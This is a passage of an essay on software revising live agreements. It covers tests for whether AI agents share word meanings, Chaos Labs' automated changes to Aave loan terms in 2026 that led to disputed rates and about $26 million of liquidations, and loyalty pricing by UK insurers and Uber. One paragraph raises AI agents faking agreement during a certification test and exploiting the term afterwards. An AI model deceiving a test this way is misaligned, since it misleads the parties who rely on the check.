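An agreement can drift without any change to its text. The box contract allows a surcharge on rush orders. Suppose the buyer's agent counts an order as a rush if it is needed within three days, while the box maker's agent uses seven. Both agents apply a 6% surcharge to "rush orders", and the managers see nothing wrong until the invoices stop matching. The agents may have used the same definition until one firm updated its model or changed its instructions.

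Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing how agents use a word instead of asking them to define it. For "rush order", the procedure would go like this:

1. The parties collect cases that both agents can examine, here past orders, and give each a permanent reference number.
2. Each agent answers yes, no or neutral to whether the term applies to each order. The answers go into a shared log that neither side can secretly alter.
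3. The parties count the orders on which both agents answered yes or no. They divide this by the number on which at least one agent did so, which gives the coverage. Very low coverage means that the agents rarely both have a view.
4. Among the orders on which both answered yes or no, the parties count the contradictions.
5. They calculate a cautious upper estimate of the true contradiction rate, since a small sample may look good by luck.
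6. If the estimate is below an agreed threshold and the coverage is high enough, the term is certified. For decisions on which the agents must agree, they use only certified terms.

The fifth step uses a standard statistical formula, the Wilson upper bound. If the agents contradict each other on a share p of k comparable cases, the bound is

u = (p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

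where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 100 comparable orders and a threshold of 5%, one contradiction gives a bound of 4.4% and the term passes. Two contradictions give 5.9% and it fails. With no contradictions at all, the parties still need at least 52 comparable orders. A new contract won't have that many, so the parties would have to add invented ones.

Certification can go out of date, so the parties repeat the test at intervals on fresh cases and withdraw any term that fails. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated this with two agents and six color words, and partway through changed what one agent meant by one of the words. When the list of certified words stayed fixed, disagreement on them rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the affected word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but it also shortened the list.

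A shorter list of certified words is a serious drawback for a contract. In simulations where the two agents' meanings were random, certification cut disagreement from 40.7% to 1.8%, but this was because no word passed in 95 of 100 runs, which left the agents with almost nothing to talk about. In a small test with real language models trained to classify online content differently, two of six words passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. The parties to the box contract can't stop using "rush order" while one of them charges for rush orders, so if the term fails certification, people have to decide what it means.

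Schoenegger and colleagues only sketch the part of the procedure that lets agents restore a failed term themselves. The agent that has given more definite answers becomes the reference, the other adopts its meaning, and the parties test the term again. This looks like a bad rule for a contract because it favors whichever agent is less willing to answer "neutral", and neither agent's habits necessarily match what the managers meant when they signed.

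A successful test shows only that the agents agree with each other. If both agents take "rush order" to mean seven days but both managers meant three, the term will still pass with a perfect score. The managers could guard against this by classifying a few dozen sample orders themselves at signing and testing both agents against those answers. Testing single words also misses disagreements about phrases, as when two agents agree on what counts as "reasonable" and what counts as a "surcharge" but disagree on what counts as a reasonable surcharge.

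The guarantee also holds only if agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues doubt that current AI systems can plan well enough to fake agreement during a test and exploit the term later. But in a commercial contract the agent doesn't need to plan this, because the firm that owns it can change its instructions the day after the test. Retesting at unpredictable times would make such a change riskier for the firm.

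### A promise or a setting

A bakery's contract with a flour mill sets delivery at 6 a.m. The mill's scheduling software stores 6 a.m. as a preferred time, with an assumed cost for each hour of delay, and moves the delivery to 7:15 whenever the fuel savings exceed the cost of the delay. The bakery and the mill agree on what 6 a.m. means but disagree about whether the mill may change it.

The contract may not settle the question, because one clause gives the time and another lets the mill "adjust schedules for operational reasons". A salesperson may have assured the bakery that the time would never change, while the engineer who set up the software saw only a number in a table, with no note explaining why the bakery wanted that time. The same kind of disagreement led to a dispute over a minimum interest rate on a loan.

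People and AI agents may also differ on what counts as a promise. In the hold-up experiments, people seemed to feel entitled to a price that the buyer was free to renegotiate, while AI agents gave that price no weight. A human supplier could therefore believe the buyer had promised a price while the buyer's agent treated it as an opening position, even though neither had misread the text.

The parties can avoid much of this drift by marking each term at signing as fixed, adjustable within a range, or freely adjustable. Both need to see the marks, because if the mill puts them only in its own software's mandate, the bakery may never learn that its delivery time was adjustable. They also need to consider how terms interact, since a fixed delivery time does little for the bakery if the software can move the delivery point to a depot across town.

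### Adaptation or drift?

A supporter of self-driving contracts could argue that distance from the original terms is no sign of failure, because the parties wanted an agreement that changes. This argument is partly right. Fehr and colleagues' experiment showed that an agreement can fail its purpose because nobody revised it.

But the parties didn't necessarily accept every change the software might make. The hotel agreed that the inspection schedule could change, but it still wanted heating in January. A practical way to tell adaptation from drift is to ask whether both parties, knowing the new facts, would have accepted the change at the start. A price rise that rescues a deal when the seller's costs jump should pass this test, because both sides gain from it. A price cut that a buyer makes merely because it can should fail, because no new fact justifies it. The hotel's new schedule also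 fails, because the hotel wouldn't have accepted it had it known about the breakdown risk.

When the parties consider what they would have agreed to "knowing the new facts," they should imagine discussing those facts at signing as possibilities, without knowing whether they would happen. Suppose the bakery pays extra to fix its gas price for three years, and the market price then doubles. If the parties had discussed a possible doubling at signing, the bakery would have refused any increase, since it was paying to avoid one. If they had known for certain that the price would double, the gas supplier would never have agreed to the old price. Assuming that certainty would therefore justify an increase and take away the protection the bakery had paid for.

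The test also has to cover the total change. The box maker might have accepted a 2% cut in April because paper had become cheaper, and another in May, but might not have accepted a price of 78 cents after a year. A cap on the total change limits how far a term can end up from its original value, but the box maker might have rejected a change well within the cap, or accepted one beyond it if costs had changed enough.

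Often nobody can be sure of the answer, because each party has a reason to remember the original purpose in a way that suits it now, and an LLM asked to decide may default to what is usual in the market, as Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest. The test works best for finding clear failures. It would work better if each party wrote a few sentences at signing about why it wanted the deal and both agreed on some sample cases. A line such as "The hotel must not lose heating between November and March" would have been enough to stop the cut in inspections.

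The test measures whether a revision is faithful to the original bargain, which may have been unfair. A box maker desperate for work might have accepted almost any terms at the start, so a harsh revision could pass. The parties can also change their minds. If the hotel's owner learns about the breakdown risk and still prefers the cheaper schedule, perhaps because the hotel now closes in winter, the owner has made a new agreement, and the old purpose no longer matters. But the owner has to understand what is changing, and clicking "accept" on a $200 discount doesn't show that they do.

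## What happened when software revised the terms of live loans?

Companies rarely publish what their software does to contracts in force, which makes drift in real agreements hard to study. Aave, a lending service that runs as programs on public blockchains, chiefly Ethereum, is an exception because anyone can look up each change to its loan terms. In February and March 2026, software run by an outside firm, Chaos Labs, changed those terms. The changes led first to a public dispute and then to the forced sale of about $26 million of borrowers' collateral.

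The software was a control algorithm, not an LLM. It measured market conditions and calculated new settings from them, much as a thermostat does. The case is therefore good evidence about delegating revision to software, but weak evidence of how a language model would do the same job.

### How an Aave loan works

Depositors put tokens into a shared pool, and borrowers take loans from it after posting other tokens as collateral. The loans have no end date, and the interest rate floats. Holders of Aave's own token, collectively called the Aave DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), vote on the rules. The DAO paid two firms, Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk, to advise it on risk. It also let Chaos Labs' software change certain terms directly, within limits on how large and how frequent the changes could be. This is close to the shared system in Casey and Niblett's self-driving contract, with an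 outside supplier revising the terms for both sides. A borrower who dislikes a change can only repay the loan and leave.

The February dispute concerned the pool of WETH, a token version of Ethereum's currency, ether. The interest rate there depends on utilization, the share of the pool that is out on loan. When utilization nears 100%, depositors who want their money back have to wait until someone repays a loan or makes a new deposit. Aave therefore raises the rate gently as utilization climbs to a certain level, known as the kink, and steeply above it.

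At the start of February the kink was at 92%. The rate climbed from zero to 2.35% as utilization went from zero to the kink, and could climb by another 8 percentage points between the kink and 100%. Aave calls this second number slope2. For any utilization u above the kink,

rate = 2.35% + slope2 × (u − 92%) / (100% − 92%)

At 96% utilization, halfway between the kink and 100%, a borrower paid 2.35% plus half of 8%, or 6.35%. Before Chaos Labs' software took over, slope2 was fixed at 20%, and the same borrower would have paid 12.35%.

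### What the DAO approved

*Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (Chaos Labs, 2025) describes a drawback of the fixed, steep slope. Many WETH borrowers are "loopers". They post yield-earning staked ether as collateral, borrow ether against it, stake that too, and repeat until they hold five to ten times what their own money would buy. Their profit margin is often only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so a small rise in the borrowing rate turns it into a loss. If one large depositor withdraws, utilization jumps, the rate jumps with it, and the loopers may all unwind at once, which can push down the price of the staked tokens that secure the loans.

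Chaos Labs proposed to start with a lower slope2 and raise it only if the shortage lasted. Above the kink, slope2 would grow like this:

new slope2 = old slope2 × e^(k × φ × t)

Here t is the time elapsed, φ is how far utilization has gone from the kink (0) toward 100% (1), and k sets the speed. If Chaos Labs chose k so that slope2 would double in a day at full utilization, then at 96% utilization, where φ is one half, slope2 would go from 8% to 11.3% after one day and 16% after two. Once utilization fell below the kink, slope2 would shrink back toward a minimum at a predictable pace.

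The proposal required the cost of staying in debt to rise with both how far utilization exceeded the kink and how long it stayed there. It also required the system to keep rates within bounds "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". LlamaRisk supported the idea but warned that much would depend on the tuning, and token holders approved it in an Aave DAO vote. In a later post, Chaos Labs set slope2 for WETH at 8% and explained that the specification "initially sets slope2 to its minimum value in each market".

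In the terms used earlier, these two documents were the system's mandate. Few revising systems have one so detailed or so public.

### February 2026

LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) is an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the system's first real test. The main events were:

| Time (UTC) | Event | slope2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | Utilization passes the 92% kink | 8.0% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | First update, with utilization at 95.42% | 6.5% |
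| 7 February, 03:00 | First increase | 8.36% |
| 7 February, 11:00 | Second increase | 9.75% |
| 7 February, 15:00 | Chaos Labs moves the kink from 92% to 94% | 9.75% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Last of several reductions | 6.73% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | Utilization starts to pass the new kink | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | Utilization peaks at 99.85% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | First increase after the second spike | 9.15% |

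The first update made borrowing cheaper when more than 95% of the pool was lent out. It cut slope2 from 8% to 6.5%, so borrowers at that moment paid 5.13% instead of 5.77%. On a $1 million loan, that difference comes to only about $10 over the 14 hours the cut lasted. The cut matters more for depositors, who rely on a rising rate to make borrowers repay, which frees up money for withdrawals.

Moving the kink helped borrowers more than the cut did, though people argued about it less. Utilization was 93.82% at the time, so the pool went from above the kink to just below it. Calculated from the curve, the rate dropped from about 4.6% to 2.4%. The move also meant that slope2 would stop growing for as long as utilization stayed below the kink. As with the bakery's delivery time, a rule about one term gave less protection because the other side could change a related term.

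A week later, two large depositors withdrew within hours of each other, one of them taking 69,378 WETH (about $139 million). Utilization reached 99.85%, which left almost nothing for others to withdraw. The rate rose to 9.01%, just short of the 9.18% maximum possible with slope2 at 6.73%. The maximum would have been 10.45% with slope2 at 8%, and 22.45% with slope2 at the old 20%. The software did not raise slope2 until 43 hours after utilization passed the kink. LlamaRisk reports that slope2's second spell below 8% lasted 125 consecutive hours, although the start and end times in its report are only 101 hours apart.

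Of the 13.27 points between 9.18% and 22.45%, 12 come from the reduction from 20% to 8% that Chaos Labs had announced when automation began, not from how the software behaved in February. The other 1.27 come from the fall below 8%. The software could not have restored 20% in time, because its limits allowed a change of at most four points every eight hours and utilization peaked 11 hours after passing the kink.

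### A minimum or a starting value?

LlamaRisk concluded that the system had not followed its published specification. The system had lowered slope2 when it should have raised it, set it below the stated minimum, and then left it unchanged for days while utilization was far above the kink.

Chaos Labs rejected this in a reply on Aave's forum. It said 8% was an initial calibration, which LlamaRisk had mistaken for an enforced floor. The cut to 6.5% was deliberate, it said, because returns from staking ether had fallen and it thought high rates would add to borrowers' costs without making the pool safer. It attributed the long pauses to the limits on updates and to an internal rule that skips very small changes. It said it had deliberately slowed the growth of slope2 during the second spike. New stakers were waiting more than 60 days to stake their ether, and Chaos Labs feared a sudden increase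 would set off the rush to unwind that the system was meant to prevent.

This makes some sense, because a looper earns the staking yield minus the borrowing rate. When the yield falls, a lower borrowing rate is enough to make looping unprofitable. A slope2 of 6.5% might have put as much pressure on loopers in February as 8% had a few months earlier.

The proposal that token holders approved lists the floors among the values to recalibrate as markets change, so 8% was not meant to be permanent. But it also calls for a documented process with recorded inputs and criteria, and LlamaRisk, whose job was to check such decisions, did not know why the value had dropped. The proposal also requires the cost of borrowing to keep rising while utilization stays above the kink. In its reply, Chaos Labs counted this growth under stress among the design's structural guarantees, not the settings it was free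 to adjust. A cut at 95% utilization is hard to reconcile with that guarantee. The available evidence favors Chaos Labs on whether the 8% floor could change, but LlamaRisk on lowering it during a shortage.

Both firms had something to gain. Chaos Labs was defending its own product, and LlamaRisk was a competitor that took over Chaos Labs' work two months later.

### What the public record can settle

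The blockchain shows how the rate changed and when. It also shows that no contract enforced an 8% minimum, since Aave's contracts accepted 6.5%. But the growth speed, the rate of decay and the upper and lower bounds were inside Chaos Labs' system. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the approved formula, applied to the February data, produces the values the software set.

The record also does not show whether a person or the program chose 6.5%, and the two cases would need different remedies. Chaos Labs called the cut "a deliberate decision", but described the slow response a week later as a policy "derived by our algorithm". If staff made the cut, the firm overrode an automatic rule without telling the people who had approved the rule. If the program made it, the program was following a different rule from the one Chaos Labs had published.

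It is also uncertain whether a higher rate would have helped. LlamaRisk believes the shortage lasted longer than it would have under the old 20%. Chaos Labs points out that depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ETH from 2 February while loans shrank by only about 340,000, with no loss to the pool, and takes this as a sign of an orderly adjustment. Neither comparison shows what would have happened with a different rate. LlamaRisk's own comments on the original proposal weaken its case. In them, it found that repayments in mid-2025 jumped by about 4,000 WETH an hour once the rate passed 4%, but it found no significant further jump at 6.5%. In February the rate was above 4% for much of the first spike and reached 9% in the second, so the most sensitive borrowers already had reason to repay, though a jump to 20% might still have led others to do so.

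Chaos Labs promised timely updates on its parameters and algorithm. A forum member responded by asking again for a one-off account of the episode, with a timeline and the exact internal values, because future updates could not explain what had already happened. Three weeks after the second spike, a different program caused a clear failure.

### 10 March 2026

Borrowers also depend on the price at which Aave values their collateral. One common form of collateral is wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and accumulates its rewards. Its value in stETH, a related token, rises by less than 0.1% a week. An attacker who faked a sudden jump in that exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist. Aave guards against this with a ceiling on the exchange rate, called CAPO (correlated asset price oracle). An oracle here is a service that feeds data to programs on a blockchain.

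CAPO starts from a past exchange rate, takes the date of that rate, and allows for a certain amount of growth since:

ceiling = reference rate + growth allowed since the reference date

Growth has to be counted from the date of the rate it is added to. Last year's rate plus a year of growth gives a reasonable ceiling, and so does last week's rate plus a week of growth, but last year's rate plus a week of growth gives a ceiling that is much too low.

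Token holders had voted to let software recalibrate these values, in the Aave DAO's *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*. The program that did so went live on 10 March. Its developers call it a "Risk Agent", but it was another control algorithm, an agent only in the sense that it had permission to act. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what its first update did:

1. The program set out to replace the old reference rate and date with the values from seven days earlier. This meant raising the rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, or by 6.1%.
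2. Aave's contract allowed the reference rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it went up only to 1.1919.
3. No equivalent limit held back the date, which moved the whole way.
4. CAPO added one week's growth to 1.1919 and arrived at a ceiling of 1.1939. The true exchange rate was about 2.85% higher, so Aave valued the collateral at the ceiling instead.

The old rate and date had done no harm. Both were more than a year out of date, but they matched, and the ceiling stayed above the market. The new pair would also have worked without the 3% limit. This is the same kind of error as moving the box contract's payment deadline without changing its interest clause. Here, though, the system had calculated both changes correctly but could make only one of them in full.

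### Who lost money

Aave calculates a health factor for each borrower, which is the value of the collateral, multiplied by the fraction Aave counts as security, divided by the debt. When it falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral worth somewhat more. A 2.85% drop in the collateral's price lowers a health factor of 1.05 to 1.02, which is still safe, but lowers one of 1.02 to 0.99. Many loopers have health factors that close to 1 because a setting called E-Mode lets people borrow more when the prices of the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together.

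The error led to the liquidation of 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The borrowers lost much less than that because the liquidators paid off debt in exchange. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) puts the damage to borrowers at about $1.03 million over 47 liquidations. This is consistent with the roughly 499 ETH that liquidators gained, mostly by buying collateral below its true price.

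Nobody reviewed the update before it took effect. According to Rekt's *Aave*, an account by a site that covers failures in crypto finance, Chaos Labs' system submitted the new values at 11:46 UTC. A separate program from another contractor, BGD Labs, put them into effect one Ethereum block later, or about 12 seconds. The liquidations were over within about two minutes. LlamaRisk noticed them within minutes and warned the other firms, but those 34 accounts had already been liquidated. Chaos Labs then cut new borrowing of wstETH to almost nothing and corrected the reference rate by hand. By LlamaRisk's count, the price had stayed too low for more than four hours.

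### Whose mistake was it?

The *Post-Mortem* blamed a configuration misalignment in Aave's contracts, and denied any flaw in the design of CAPO or of Chaos Labs' own software. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), posted in the same forum thread, disagreed. It argued that the 3% limit was a known, fixed feature of the contract, and that the software's job was to produce updates that fit within it. It added that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error, and proposed several checks.

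When forum members pressed the point, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the system's operator, regardless of the root cause. It now described an integration gap between its software and Aave's contracts, which appeared only because the reference rate had gone so long without an update. In a normal week, that rate would have needed to rise by less than 0.1%, well below the 3% limit.

LlamaRisk's account seems more accurate. The stale value and the limit were both public, so Chaos Labs could have found the conflict with a single multiplication before the program's first run. The first fixes Chaos Labs listed were also mostly changes to its own process, including a check that no update can put the ceiling below the current exchange rate. It was discussing with BGD Labs further protections in Aave's contracts.

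Chaos Labs also pointed to its record of what it described as thousands of parameter updates carried out safely and without incident. That record is evidence that routine automated revision can work, but it had little bearing on this update. The program was new, and it was making a correction about 80 times larger than a normal week's. Chaos Labs' other systems also adjusted the caps on how much of each token people could deposit or borrow. A slightly wrong cap rarely hurts someone who already has a loan, whereas a slightly wrong collateral price can end the loan within seconds, and the total number of updates doesn't show how many were of the dangerous kind. "Without incident" also depends on what people notice. A mass liquidation is obvious at once, but the February rate changes became an issue only because LlamaRisk went through the hourly data.

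As the *Post-Mortem* emphasized, Aave incurred no bad debt, meaning that no loan was left without enough collateral to cover it. But borrowers had lost collateral through no fault of their own. The plan was to reimburse them with 141.5 ETH recovered from the liquidations, about 13 ETH in fees, and up to 345 ETH from the DAO's treasury. When a forum member asked whether Chaos Labs would contribute, the firm mentioned only the recovered money and the treasury. The token holders, who had approved the system, would therefore cover up to about 70% of the liquidators' gains, while the plan included no payment from Chaos Labs, which ran it.

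### Who revises the terms now

Chaos Labs announced on 6 April that it was leaving Aave after three years. The trade journalist yyctrader reported in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding* that it cited both a fundamental disagreement over how to manage risk and inadequate funding. Aave Labs, the company that develops the software, disputed this in the forum thread *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*. It said it had suggested that Chaos Labs' budget could keep growing, and that Chaos Labs' staff had not raised the same concerns in calls about Aave's new version. The departure came four weeks after the liquidations, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it. BGD Labs had already left on 1 April, and a third contractor was winding down.

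The automated revisions, which had needed no signature, stopped almost at once. Chaos Labs planned to switch off its software for interest rates, caps and certain token prices during a 30-day handover, and LlamaRisk confirmed that no updates had appeared since 8 April. People now made the changes by hand. LlamaRisk recommended each change, and both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs had to sign it before it took effect. Manual changes had already required two signatures, which previously came from Chaos Labs and BGD Labs.

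Manual revision is slower. In its farewell statement, Chaos Labs said its software had made hundreds of updates a month across more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for August lists 13 sets of manual changes. One set can cover several markets, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the number of updates probably fell sharply. LlamaRisk did not want to keep making changes manually. It complained of the workload and the dependence on a few key people, and admitted that its manual process also required the DAO to trust calculations that nobody outside could verify.

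LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* therefore proposed bringing automation back in a different form. The first version covers Pendle principal tokens, which pay out a fixed amount on a set date, as a bond does. The DAO would own all the contracts, and the blockchain would record the settings behind each calculation, which is the information missing from the February dispute. The rule limits how far the collateral price can fall in one step but lets it rise freely, because only a fall can push a borrower into liquidation. LlamaRisk intends to move slope2 and CAPO onto the same system later. By August it had installed the software on Ethereum, but the DAO still had to vote on switching it on.

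Authority over Aave's terms has become more divided. An outside firm, Sentora, sets the risk terms for three lending markets that opened in October on Aave V4, the latest version of the service, according to EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Opens Three Ethereum Markets With Sentora Setting Risk Terms* (2026). On the older version, where both failures took place, LlamaRisk was still bringing major changes to the forum in November. One was a plan to freeze three tokens that served as $538.6 million of collateral, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). A forum user signing as the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked for a separate vote on that token.

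## How does the weaker party lose when terms keep changing?

Aave's borrowers lost collateral because of a software error, but the weaker party to an agreement can also lose when the software works as its owner intended. Each revision is an offer, and the owner can use the weaker party's response to judge how much more that party might put up with in the next one.

### Learning from answers

Suppose a firm sells a service over two periods at no cost to itself. Half the customers value the service at 100 per period and half at 60, but the firm can't tell which are which. Customers buy if the price is no higher than what the service is worth to them.

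| Plan | High-value customer pays | Low-value customer pays | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in both periods | 60 + 60 | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| 100 in both periods | 100 + 100 | 0 + 0 | 100 |
| 100 first, then 100 for those who bought and 60 for the rest | 100 + 100 | 0 + 60 | 130 |
| The same plan, if customers foresee it | 0 + 60 | 0 + 60 | 60 |

In the third plan, the firm uses the first price to identify high-value customers, since only they pay 100. It earns an average of 50 in the first period instead of 60, then earns 80 in the second.

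The plan fails if customers anticipate it. A high-value customer who pays 100 twice gains nothing, because the price equals the full value of the service. One who refuses the first offer looks like a low-value customer, pays 60 in the second period and gains 40. If all high-value customers do this, the firm earns half of what the fixed price would have earned. It could win them back by lowering the first price to 60, but the plan would then earn only 110, still less than the 120 from the fixed price.

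Acquisti and Varian (2005), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, proved a more general version of this. The seller gains nothing by basing prices on past purchases if customers look ahead, their valuations stay the same, and the seller can commit to a pricing plan. It can gain if enough customers fail to look ahead, or if it uses the history to give returning customers a better service.

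In the two-period example, the plan beats the fixed price only if fewer than one in seven high-value customers see through it and refuse the first offer. With more frequent revision, the plan can beat the fixed price despite many more refusals, because the firm pays for the test once and then earns an extra 20 per customer in every later period. Over twelve periods, the plan earns 930 per customer and the fixed price 720, and the plan stays ahead until about 78% of high-value customers refuse the first offer. However, those customers also gain more by refusing, 440 instead of 40, so more of them may learn to do it.

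Two features of real agreements make refusal harder than it is in the example. First, a box maker can't pose as a new customer or supplier while its contract is running, whereas a shopper can sometimes open a new account. Second, refusal can cause a loss. The high-value customer lost nothing by refusing because it would have gained nothing by buying at the first price, but a driver who refuses a trip loses the fare, and a supplier that refuses a lower price may lose its largest customer. Bluffing is too risky for a party with poor alternatives, so its answers tend to reveal what terms it would really accept.

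### The ratchet effect

Good performance can also bring harsher terms. Suppose a courier earns £4 a parcel and delivers 25 parcels a day, for £100. The courier finds a better route, delivers 30 parcels a day and earns £120. If the delivery company's software then cuts the rate to £3.33 because the courier is earning more than usual, the courier again earns about £100 a day, but for delivering five more parcels.

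Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year. A courier who expects the cut will keep delivering 25 parcels, so the company also loses the benefit of the better route.

The result resembles hold-up, but hold-up requires an investment that a party can't undo. Here the courier may have invested nothing, but can't take back the information that 30 parcels a day is possible. The company could promise not to use that information, but if it regularly retrains its software on all its delivery records, the software may use the information anyway, without any manager deciding to break the promise.

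### Inertia and lock-in

Software can also learn from customers who do nothing. Economists use the term inertia when customers keep an arrangement even though changing it would save them money, as many do. Lock-in means that something discourages them from leaving, such as a fee, an afternoon of paperwork or the loss of a good rating on a platform.

If a customer values the time and trouble of switching to a rival at £40, the current supplier can charge up to £40 more than the rival and still keep that customer. If the customer never compares prices, the supplier can charge even more. Small increases help the supplier, because a rise of £15 a year may never prompt the customer to compare.

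The owner does best if it can tell these customers from the ones who do compare, because it can then raise prices only for those who seem unlikely to leave. That way it loses very little business, whereas raising everyone's price would drive away the alert customers.

### Insurance renewals in the UK

For years, UK home and motor insurers practised "price walking", which means raising a customer's price at each renewal. In a 2020 market study, their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that most insurers used complex pricing techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and took this into account when setting prices. The FCA estimated that six million policyholders were paying high or very high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion that year, about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk.

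Some insurers also made leaving harder, for example by selling policies online but requiring a phone call to cancel automatic renewal. Many customers did not know that prices rose this way, and those who paid the most were less likely to understand how renewing affected their premium.

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) gives average prices for 2019 to 2021. New home insurance customers paid £176.64 and existing ones £272.02, or 54% more. In motor insurance, existing customers paid slightly less than new ones, but they were much less risky to insure, so the insurers' expected profit margin still rose with every year a customer stayed. A driver who looked only at the bill might not have noticed the loss, because it came from the price not falling enough to match the lower risk.

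Since January 2022, insurers may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. In the two-period example, this rule would stop the firm from charging previous buyers 100 while offering new ones 60, and the firm would go back to charging everyone 60. Insurers must also let customers cancel automatic renewal through the same channels they used to buy the policy.

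### What the renewal rule achieved

Chan and colleagues, who are economists at the FCA, evaluated the rule in July 2025. They collected roughly a 10% sample of policies from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering the start of 2019 to early 2024. The averages changed as follows:

| | Before the rule (2019–2021) | After the rule (2022 to early 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
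| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers almost halved, from £95 to £49, but nearly all of the change came from higher prices for new customers. Existing customers still benefited, because their premiums stayed flat while insurers' expected claims costs rose by 49% between the two periods, mostly during high inflation. In motor insurance the gap widened, which the FCA counts as a success because new customers are riskier.

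Simple averages can't separate the rule's effect from inflation, and the rule applied to every insurer at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore grouped the policies by insurer, sales channel and type of cover, then measured how steeply each group's margin had risen with each year of loyalty before 2022. Groups with steep price walking had to change a lot to comply with the rule, while groups with none had to change very little. If the rule lowered prices, average prices in the groups with steep price walking should have fallen relative to those in the groups with none.

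Motor insurance prices fell by an average of £6.63 per policy. Over ten years this would save customers about £1.6 billion, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion. For home insurance, the analysis found no statistically significant effect on average prices, so there may have been no effect or the method may have missed it.

These estimates measure the average price across all customers. The rule could therefore protect loyal customers without lowering the average, by making people who switch every year pay more. The FCA had expected that some regular switchers might lose out. The evidence that price walking declined is stronger, since margins rose much less steeply with loyalty after 2022 in both markets. But this comparison also has problems, because the earlier period included the Covid lockdowns, several insurers changed how they estimated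 claims, and another set of consumer protection rules came into force in 2023.

Margins still rise slightly with loyalty. Insurers say this is because people who choose a policy for reasons other than price tend to accept a higher margin from the start and are also more likely to stay. The FCA accepts this explanation. The rule bars insurers from charging customers more for having stayed, but it still lets them charge a higher margin to the kind of customer who tends to stay, as long as new customers of that kind pay it too.

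### Uber's drivers

Insurers revise a premium once a year, while Uber sets a driver's pay separately for every trip. When the company started in the UK, it kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, of a fare based on time and distance. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it had extended it across the UK. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

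Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. They got the data without Uber's cooperation by using data protection law, which lets anyone demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The drivers authorized Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, to make these requests for them. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver with no trip number linking them, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times.

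Uber drivers earned £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing and £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before paying for fuel, insurance and repairs. These figures include all the time a driver was logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only time spent driving to or with a passenger, and by that measure hourly pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

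Binns and colleagues found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. The mean stayed at 25%, because on other trips Uber took very little or paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber told the BBC that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports this, but Uber can keep more of the total fares while its mean share per trip stays the same. If Uber takes £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its shares are 10% and 40%, which average 25%, yet it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. The study found that Uber did take a larger share of more expensive trips. It estimates that the money Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

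That comparison lacks usable figures on Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because a field in Uber's data changed meaning in February 2022. The "before" figure instead comes from January 2020 to February 2022, a period dominated by the pandemic. Uber also calculates its share differently, by first subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees.

The study's claim about predictability is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and tested how well they predicted pay in later years. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about pay may have stopped being useful.

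Yet in the same results, a model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data, almost as good as the 0.89 from a model trained on 2023 data. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge worthless, the 2019 model should have failed too. A change in how Uber recorded the data may explain part of the −54. The drivers' more basic complaint, that they can no longer calculate their pay from a formula, doesn't depend on these models.

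The 258 drivers volunteered through a campaigning organization, out of about 100,000 in the UK, so drivers with grievances may be overrepresented. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of changes in demand or in the number of drivers, as its authors acknowledge. The University of Oxford's *Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* is less careful and states that dynamic pricing caused the changes.

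### Does Uber learn what each driver will accept?

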